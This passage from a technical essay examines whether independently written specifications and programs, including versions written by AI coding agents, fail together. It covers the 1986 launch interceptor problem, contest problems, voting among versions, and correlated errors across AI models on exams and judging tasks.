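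It can be hard to tell a fault from an acceptable difference. When the PODS researchers repeated their comparison of programs, they initially missed two faults. Bishop notes that one of these may not have been a fault, given "a quite reasonable interpretation of the specification". In other cases both answers are acceptable. A railway signalling program may stop either of two trains to let the other pass, and a customer might not mind which. Neither specification is wrong, but engineers still have to make the programs choose the same train.

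Programmers find many ambiguities by asking questions, without a second specification. Teams in the NASA navigation experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in the later flight-control experiment at Iowa. Bishop warns that a poor initial specification can overload the person answering questions. But programmers ask only about passages they notice are unclear. A second specification can also expose a passage that two people each found clear but understood differently.

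### Mistakes that start with the customer

Comparing two specifications written from one customer's statement can reveal only the defects that their authors handle differently. Suppose the shop owner forgets to mention that delivery to remote islands costs £12. Both authors will specify a £4 charge everywhere, and a proof that their specifications are equivalent will not reveal the missing rule. If the owner mistakenly writes that the £50 applies before vouchers, careful authors will both copy the mistake. The chance that both are wrong is then 100%, compared with 25% in the earlier example, where half the readers misunderstood the wording.

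An author who has to decide how vouchers affect the threshold may notice that the document doesn't cover this, or may choose a different answer from the other author, which can reveal the omission. The omissions most likely to go unnoticed concern situations that neither author thinks about. An author who knows the business might think of the islands even if the document doesn't mention them, so a second author with different experience may be more useful than one who uses a different notation.

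Bishop makes a similar point about N-version programming as a whole. Independent scrutiny can reveal inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions, but the system remains vulnerable if the customer specified the wrong requirement. Relying too much on diverse software may then produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

Bishop suggests applying diversity at a higher level, by building protective systems that do different things. Canadian CANDU nuclear reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so no vote between them is needed. If engineers derive the requirements for each system separately, a mistake in one set need not appear in the other. This protection is still limited by what the engineers believe about the reactor. Where functional diversity is impractical, Bishop considers N-version programming viable if the requirements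 are well established, as they are for railway signalling.

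## Experiments with programs written by AI models

Now that AI models can write versions cheaply, researchers have begun to repeat the experiments that others ran with human programmers. In 2026, three groups had AI models write dozens or thousands of versions of the same program, ran them on the same inputs and counted the joint failures. All three found that AI-written programs generally fail together far more often than they would if their failures were statistically independent. Their results differed on how much changing the programming language reduces joint failures.

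### The 1986 problem, given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the launch interceptor specification, word for word, to coding agents. A coding agent is an AI model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it read files, write programs and run them. The researchers used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. They asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Like the students in 1986, the agents received 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers to six digits, but no suggested algorithm.

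Forty-eight programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Of the 21 that failed, 12 were never delivered in the required form, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. The Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program. The rejection rate therefore mostly reflects unfinished programs.

The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the students' 27. The average program failed on 387 inputs, compared with 702 in 1986. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average would have been 173.

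Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The 1986 test statistic gives z = 29.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students' programs, which might mean that the AI-written programs were less alike.

That comparison is misleading, because an input on which 18 programs fail counts the same as an input on which two do. The worst program also inflates the expected number. It failed so often that its failures would have coincided with those of other programs about 85 times by chance alone. Leaving it out reduces the expected number to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429.

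Failing programs often failed on exactly the same inputs, even when they were written in different languages (81 of 146 pairs) or came from different harnesses (87 of 158 pairs).

### One mistake about circles

Several of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program should compare that radius with the radius of the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the AI-written programs instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

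A triangle's smallest enclosing circle is the same as its circumcircle unless the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. In that case, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, a program that uses the circumcircle will incorrectly report that the points don't fit.

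Ron and colleagues include an example program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Pascal. The program first checks that no two points are farther apart than the permitted diameter. For a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, this check is enough, but the program also calculates the circumcircle and uses that result.

Such triangles are common, but the mistake rarely changed an output. A condition is true if any suitable set of points in the input satisfies it, so an error about one set usually makes no difference. This is the masking effect that Bishop described. Masking also let the fault pass the acceptance test, because a fault that causes 419 failures in a million inputs has only about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random ones.

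The published totals make it possible to reconstruct how the 21 failing programs overlapped.

| Number of programs | Failures of each | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 419 | All on the same 419 inputs |
| 1 | About 970 | Includes the same 419 |
| 1 | 10,469 | Includes the same 419 |
| 2 | 10 | Both on the same 10 inputs |
| 1 | About 435 | None |

This reconstruction reproduces the average of 387 failures and the 429 joint failures. It also reproduces the 121 pairs of programs with identical failures that Ron and colleagues counted, 34 within a harness and 87 between harnesses. Sixteen programs form 120 of these pairs, and the two programs that share ten inputs form the other.

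In a later post on Shape of Code, Derek Jones counted 14 programs with 421 wrong outputs each and asked whether they all contained the same mistake, which they very probably did. In the reconstruction, every failing Rust program belongs to the group of 16, and Ron and colleagues found that the Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14. Both are circle conditions applied to points separated by a given number of other points.

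### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 triples of the 48 programs. The average triple lost its majority on 131 inputs, and 11,844 triples, or 68%, never lost it. The researchers call their result "the strongest evidence to date" that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The shared circle fault explains nearly all of the triples that still failed. A triple fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18 programs that fail there. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 and 30 choices for the third member, so 153 × 30 = 4,590 triples have exactly two such members. Another 816 triples have all three members from the 18, which brings the total to 5,406.

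The experiment had 17,296 − 11,844 = 5,452 failing triples. Subtracting the 5,406 triples that count for 419 inputs each leaves 46, each made up of the two programs that share ten inputs and one of the other 46 programs. The average is therefore (5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99, which matches the published figure.

Voting therefore eliminated every failure that was unique to one program, including about 10,000 from the worst program, but it did little to reduce failures from the circle fault. On those 419 inputs, a single program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of failing, a triple has a 31% chance, and a vote of five would have a 27% chance.

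Voting reduced the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131, a factor of three, but much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, voting reduces the average from 173 to 123, a factor of 1.4. Voting among the 1986 programs, which students wrote, reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the 48 AI-written programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million, so the real rate was more than 400 times higher. For the students' programs, the real rate was 34 times higher than independence would predict. The AI agents wrote more reliable programs than the students had, but adding a second and third version improved reliability much less.

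A developer might have done better by choosing a good agent. The 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test had no failures. If the circle fault had been spread at random among the 48 programs, the chance of all 11 being free of it would have been about 1 in 400. This suggests that the choice of agent mattered, but the 11 programs came from only a handful of related models, and the comparison was made after the results were known. The experiment also included only one program from each combination of harness, model and language, so it cannot show how much a second attempt by the same agent would have differed.

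### Was the specification to blame?

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, especially its hard or ambiguous parts. Clearer wording would help with the ambiguous parts, but not where the text is already clear and the reader gets the geometry wrong.

The circle conditions look clear. They depend on whether three points can fit inside a circle, and their wording doesn't suggest that the circle must pass through all three (the circumcircle). In their fault analysis, the researchers treat using the circumcircle as an incorrect shortcut.

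The specification is ambiguous in conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles. A program can measure an angle directly, from 0 to 180 degrees, or work with the angle on the other side, which may be larger than 180. The two methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but with the required six-digit comparison they can differ when an angle is extremely close to the limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failing programs used one method and the reference program used the other, so whether those programs were wrong depends on how one reads the specification.

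These were probably the two programs that shared ten failures. If so, the ambiguity accounts for 10 of the 429 joint failures and the circle mistake for the other 419. The remaining faults were mostly plain errors, such as measuring the distance to a line segment instead of an infinite line. The evidence fits Knight and Leveson's view that programmers in the original experiment understood the requirement but made the same mathematical mistake.

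*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) offers a similar explanation for failures in programs that three models wrote to solve combinatorial problems. Twelve problems produced 750 of the 837 wrong results in the audited category, and all three models failed on four of these problems. The authors take this as strong evidence that the problem statements caused the failures, for instance through an ambiguous output format or a long list of constraints.

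Shared failures alone can't show that a problem statement is unclear, because models that learned from similar text could also fail together on a clear one. In 16% of the audited cases, the main fault was that a program solved a familiar type of problem instead of the one in the statement. Such mistakes depend on what the model has learned as well as on the wording.

A more direct test is to change the specification and see whether the programs change. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) had three AI models convert 75 pieces of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, with and without a detailed specification. The specification increased the share of code that loaded without errors from 72.0% to 97.3%, but agreement between the models barely changed, from 83.1% to 83.8%. In a separate comparison with a live Oracle database, the converted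 code gave 19 correct results out of 42 both with and without the specification.

The models evidently agreed because they shared default choices, and most of that agreement existed before they saw the specification. The result has a wide margin of error, since the effect of the specification varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points when Grynets and colleagues repeated identical runs. Still, it suggests that agreement between versions does not prove they all followed the specification.

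Shared defaults also appear in security faults. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that three models given identical requests for automation scripts produced the same kinds of vulnerability in the same kinds of script. For example, every script that watched a folder could be directed through its configuration to files outside the intended location. Only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. The paper suggests that the models converge on similar ways of writing such scripts.

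### Two hundred and twenty-four contest problems

Measuring how much the overlap varies between tasks requires more than one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen from 1,651 after they had removed those that were too easy, too hard or too short. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The prompts were a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. With five attempts at each combination of problem, model, language and prompt, the design called for about 200,000 programs.

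The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had used an acceptance test. This removed 41% of the programs. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other test. The overlap measurements come from these partly correct programs.

Suppose two programs face the same T tests, and one fails Fᵢ of them while the other fails Fⱼ. If their failures fell at random, they would share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. The overlap score is the number of failures they actually share, minus that expected number, divided by its standard deviation:

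Z = (shared failures − FᵢFⱼ/T) / √(FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1))).

If two programs each fail four of ten tests, the expected overlap is 1.6 failures, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The pair scores 3 if they fail the same four tests, 0.5 if they share two failures, and −2 if they share none.

On ordinary inputs, the average score was 2.04, and in the average problem, 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. On edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, the average score rose to 3.39 and the proportion of significant pairs rose to 71.8%.

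The increase in Z overstates how much more alike the failures were on edge cases. Each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge-case tests, and Z grows with the number of tests even when the correlation stays the same. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on 21. Dividing the average scores by these maximums gives a correlation of roughly 0.68 on ordinary inputs and 0.77 on edge cases, a moderate increase.

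Like the 1986 statistic, the score treats every test as equally hard, so differences in difficulty can raise the score even when no two programs share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring edge cases separately, though difficulty can still vary within each group.

Researchers examined about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems and found that programs that failed on the same inputs often had the same fault. In one problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a calculation step by step instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

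Programs that failed on different inputs could also share a fault. In a problem about whether values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. A voting system can still benefit from such programs when they fail on different inputs, but they give a developer less reason to hope that a second program reflects a different understanding of the problem.

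### Voting on the contest problems

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved. They divided voting's improvement over the average program in the group by the improvement it would have produced if the programs had failed independently. For example, if the average program gets 80% of problems completely right, voting gets 84%, and voting with independent failures would get 90%, the result is 0.4.

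| Versions voting | What the versions have in common | Same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 5 | Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 5 | Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 5 | Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

A mixed group needs only two different models, languages or prompts, so a triple with two programs from one model counts as mixed. Over all groups, three versions achieved 0.43 of the available gain and five achieved 0.44. In absolute terms, reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The 0.88 is surprisingly high, because the filtering figures imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. Averaging by problem may explain some of the difference.)

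Groups drawn from the best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while the best single model, GPT-OSS, had 0.98 alone. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair and achieved 0.59 of the available gain with three versions. But a group with less correlated failures can still be less reliable than one excellent program if its other members are weaker.

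Two other studies support this. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models voted on 164 short programming problems, and the winning program was the one whose outputs most of the models reproduced. The vote was right on 90.9% of the problems, while the best single model was right on 93.3%. All four models agreed on 147 problems, and about seven of those unanimous answers were wrong. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, tested ten models and found that choosing by consensus amplified common wrong answers, an effect they called the "popularity trap". Choosing for diversity worked much better, capturing up to 95% of what a perfect selector could have gained from the same programs.

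Comparing programs can still help find mistakes. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) reports that disagreements between programs for the same task exposed more than two-thirds of the incorrect ones. The rest went undetected because the sampled programs agreed on every input tried.

### Human and AI programs on the same problems

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) used three problems from the Online Judge, the contest archive that van der Meulen and Revilla had used. People had written thousands of programs for these problems before AI models became common, and the researchers had 14 models write more in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They measured how much less often a pair of programs failed than a single program, counting a pair as failing only when both programs failed.

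Using two programs instead of one sometimes reduced failures greatly. For one problem, after the researchers had discarded unreliable programs until the average failure rate was 1 in 10 million, a pair of AI-written programs failed about 11,500 times less often than a single program, and a pair of human-written programs failed about 1,900 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed 10 million times less often.

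Such gains also don't show that the faults differed. The problem had 5,000 tests, so a faulty program failed on at least 1 test in 5,000. If the average failure rate was 1 in 10 million, at most one program in 2,000 was faulty. Even if every faulty program failed on the same single test, a random pair would fail 2,000 times less often than one program, because the two programs would rarely both be faulty. Almeida and colleagues also advise caution at such low failure rates, where one type of fault can dominate the result.

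Their comparison of the inputs on which human-written and AI-written programs failed is more informative. The same problem asks for the longest of certain number sequences that start between two given integers. The 5,000 tests covered every combination of a first integer from 1 to 100 and a second from 1 to 50. On 3,725 of them, about 43% of the human-written programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of those by commercial AI models. The first integer is larger in exactly 3,725 combinations, so many people had presumably assumed that the smaller number would come first. The commercial models seldom made this mistake, though they may have learned about it from online discussions of the problem.

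On another problem, about the prime factors of factorials, people did well, but the models' programs failed almost every test. Almeida and colleagues suspect that these programs did not print their answers in the exact format required.

People and models failed on different inputs, so combining their programs was effective. On the third problem, at an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a human-written and an AI-written program failed together 407 times less often than one program failed alone. The reduction was 212 times for two human-written programs and 119 times for two AI-written programs. On the first problem, some human–AI pairs failed together less often than independent programs would. But the human programmers had worked without AI, and people who write code with a model's help may share more of its mistakes.

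### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Changing the model has the best-supported benefit. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, all twelve models achieved more of the available gain in mixed triples than when combined with more of their own programs. Using several models instead of one raised the average share from 0.27 to 0.44, so a developer who uses only one model loses more than a third of the gain a mixture would achieve. The mixed groups still fell well short of independence. In the launch interceptor experiment, programs from several companies' models contained the circle mistake.

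The evidence on programming languages conflicts. On the 224 contest problems, mixing languages raised the achieved gain only from 0.37 to 0.44. In the launch interceptor experiment, according to the reconstructed figures, 5 of 18 Python programs, 5 of 13 Pascal programs and 8 of 17 Rust programs had the circle fault. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the programs with the fault failed on the same inputs in all three languages.

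Almeida and colleagues found a much larger effect on one problem. At an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000, a C++ program and a Java program written by AI models failed together about 44,000 times less often than a single program failed. This factor would have been 20,000 if the programs had failed independently, and it was about 4,800 for pairs drawn from all the AI-written programs at the same failure rate. On another problem, the factor for pairs of C++ and Java programs was only 349 at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 10,000 for independent failures.

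Changing the programming language can prevent some failures that involve memory, speed or very large numbers, but it probably won't stop a program from choosing the wrong circle. Almeida and colleagues studied only three problems, and their largest gains depend on small numbers of faulty programs. The more modest result from 224 problems is therefore a better guide to what a developer should expect.

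Changing the prompt had almost no effect. Mixed prompts achieved 0.44 of the available gain, compared with 0.41 for identical prompts, and the average overlap score changed by only 0.03. Asking for unconventional solutions did not make the failures noticeably less alike.

Almeida and colleagues increased the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. On two problems, pairing AI-written programs produced the largest gains at the highest temperature, 3.5 and 4.7 times. However, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the number of usable programs for one of these problems from 3,723 to 1,964. Raising the temperature made no difference to pairs of a human-written and an AI-written program.

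### The models that researchers tested

Of the three experiments, the launch interceptor experiment used the most capable models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Cursor's Composer 2.5. Nogueira and colleagues tested older or smaller models. Six of their twelve were open models with at most 16 billion parameters, and the others included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2. Almeida and colleagues combined Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other commercial models with nine open ones. By the end of 2026, companies had replaced even the newest models used in these experiments.

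Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models than weaker ones did, but that repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed on much the same inputs. On edge cases, the overlap score for two GPT-OSS programs was 1.47 higher than for one GPT-OSS program and one from another model, almost twice the average difference of 0.78. If this pattern continues as models improve, the advantage of using a second company's model over asking the same model twice will grow.

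No one appears to have published a repetition of these experiments with later models. However, for *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, write ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. They tested these and the existing human-written programs with random inputs, and found that the AI-written ones were typically at least as reliable. They had only one AI-written version of each program, so they could not measure how often two would fail together. The AI-written programs had fewer memory errors than the human-written ones but were more likely to get stuck in infinite loops, which suggests that a human version and an AI version might often fail on different inputs.

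## How often different AI models make the same error

Generating and testing programs is slow, so the experiments described so far cover few models or few problems. Results from multiple-choice exams cover far more. Several organisations publish the answers that dozens or hundreds of AI models gave to the same questions, so researchers can count how often two models get the same question wrong.

Two models that both get a question wrong may still choose different wrong answers. If a program and its check are both wrong, comparing them usually reveals a problem when their mistakes differ, but never when the mistakes are the same.

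### Wrong answers that match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for every pair of models, how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. The Hugging Face data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The data from Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options.

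When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

Some of the most similar pairs have an obvious connection, such as two Llama models from Meta that gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A developer who buys models from two companies could therefore get two that are nearly identical.

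The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair changes the agreement when the others stay the same.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different developers | 40% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

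On Helm, accuracy had about six times as much effect as a shared developer on how often two models made the same error. Two highly accurate models from rival companies were therefore more likely to give the same wrong answer than two mediocre models from one company.

### Similarity beyond chance

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions. Its difficulty is that two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

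similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 five-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/4 = 0.65. If both are right on 70 questions and choose the same wrong option on 6 of the 10 that both get wrong, they agree on 76. Their similarity is (0.76 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.31. It would be 0.43 if all ten wrong answers matched and 0.14 if none did. An older measure, which ignores whether the wrong answers match, gives 0.38 in all three cases. The full version of the similarity measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a confident answer counts for more than a near-guess.

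Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models and two collections of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both collections.

The explanation for this trend is only preliminary. The trend was steeper among models that developers had trained to follow instructions, possibly because companies use similar instruction data. For instance, the similarity between a Falcon model and a Llama model was 0.04 before such training and 0.17 after. Changing the architecture seemed to matter less.

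Similarity can rise while the number of shared errors falls. Suppose a better pair of models each make 5 mistakes in 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 4 of them. Their similarity is 0.79, compared with 0.31 for the earlier pair, but they share 4 wrong answers instead of 6. A developer who used one of the better models to check the other would let fewer mistakes through, but the check would miss 4 of the 5 mistakes, whereas the weaker check missed 6 of 20. As models improve, a checker's record on mistakes from other sources therefore becomes a worse guide to how well it catches the mistakes of the model it is paired with.

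Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

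### The effective number of votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the panel's correlated ones. Suppose each of k votes has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two votes have correlation φ. The average of the k errors then has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. These are equal when

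n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

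All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Judging by the published counts, they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, so about 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people is not always wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Rewording the question or increasing the randomness of the answers barely changed the result. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made it slightly worse, at 1.94 votes.

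Using models from different companies did not help much either. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

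The effective number of votes depends only on correlations between pairs of models, which do not determine how often a whole panel fails. For example, three models could each be wrong on half of all questions, with every pair wrong together on a quarter, as independence would predict. If there are four equally common kinds of question, all three models might get one kind wrong, while each of the other kinds is missed by a different single model. All three then fail together 25% of the time. Alternatively, every model might get one kind right, while each of the other kinds is missed by a different pair. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same, but the three models never all fail together.

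*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counted the questions that every model got wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get these questions right, so they limit the accuracy any such method can reach.

| Task | Models | Questions | Every model wrong | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, written answer | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
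| Competition programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |

The mathematics pool included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen calculated from the pairwise correlations that all 67 models would fail together on about 2.1% of the mathematics questions, but the actual figure was more than twice that. The programming result is less certain because it is based on only five problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

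At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but this result came from the format. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on ten of them. With multiple choice, some weak model in a large pool will usually guess the right option. If 20 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would be wrong only 0.3% of the time.

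These figures count every wrong answer, whether or not the models gave the same one. If 67 models give 67 different wrong answers to a mathematics question, no vote can find the right one, but anyone comparing the answers will see that something is wrong. Chen's ceiling therefore limits what a developer can gain by choosing among several programs, but it is less useful for estimating how many faults a comparison would miss.

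Chen also compared models of similar accuracy with repeated answers from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers and 0.42 between different models. Groups of three different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best model. When the models differed in accuracy, voting was often less accurate than using the best model alone. On a hard exam, votes among three models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three.

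### Accuracy or variety

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how often two models accept the same false statement. It covers 15 open models from five families and takes each model's verdict both from its output and from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

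The covariance formula explains why the benefit is so small. Two models that each accept 20% of false statements, with a correlation of 0.36, will both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this shared rate to 8.2%. Keeping the original correlation but reducing both error rates to 15% lowers the shared rate to 6.8%. A developer choosing a second model would often gain more from a more accurate model than from one in a different family.

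Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model about a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The method cannot detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. It would probably miss a shared misreading of the shop's voucher rule, since each author would apply the wrong rule consistently.

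### Agreement created by the marking

Some apparent shared errors come from the way researchers mark the answers. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will give the same correct answer and appear to make the same mistake.

Wrong answer keys could even create the trend that Kim and Goel found. Suppose 5% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models make unrelated mistakes. If each model actually gets half the questions wrong, they will choose the same option on about 35% of the questions marked wrong for both. If each actually gets only 10% wrong, the figure is 78%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both then have a wrong key.

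Faulty answer keys are unlikely to fully explain why models make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 between outputs and 0.36 between probes on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes, both higher than on the dataset with the noisiest labels. Questions with wrong keys should also look very hard, because good models seem to fail them, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity between models on the hardest questions.

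In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three were in effect "a single oracle with noise".

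That correlation is much weaker evidence of a shared mistake than it seems, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who each picked a probability at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Clearer evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, has the same problem. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, but each error was the difference between a model's rating and the same human rating.

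### Stronger models and their programs

The exam results seem to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that stronger models' programs shared fewer failures with other models' programs. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of models. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models. If most of the other models in a study are weaker, a strong model can make different errors from them and still make many of the same errors as other strong models.

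The overlap score that Nogueira and colleagues used also makes this result more likely. The score is the correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests. Two programs that fail the same eight of ten tests score 3. If one program fails eight tests and a better one fails only one of those eight, they score 0.5, even though the better program's only failure is shared. The effect's contribution to the finding depends on how unequal the programs' failure counts were.

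The studies also measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether two programs failed the same test, even if their outputs differed, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether two wrong answers matched. Stronger models could fail together less often but give more similar wrong answers when they do. A fair test would compare pairs of strong programs with pairs of weak ones that have the same number of failures, and check whether the wrong outputs in each pair match. Until someone does this, the programming result is weak evidence that better models fail more independently, especially since Ron and colleagues found the same geometrical mistake in programs written by recent models from several companies.

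### From exam answers to specifications

A four-option question has three wrong answers, while a formal specification can be wrong in countless ways, so matching mistakes should be rarer in specifications. The two leaderboards give a rough idea of how much rarer, because most Hugging Face questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Suppose two such models give the same answer for some shared reason in a certain share of cases, and otherwise choose at random among the wrong answers. That share is 40% on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face, so the part of the matching that chance does not explain changed little. If it stayed near a third however many wrong answers were possible, about a third of joint mistakes in specifications would still match. This is a large extrapolation from two leaderboards with different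 models and questions.

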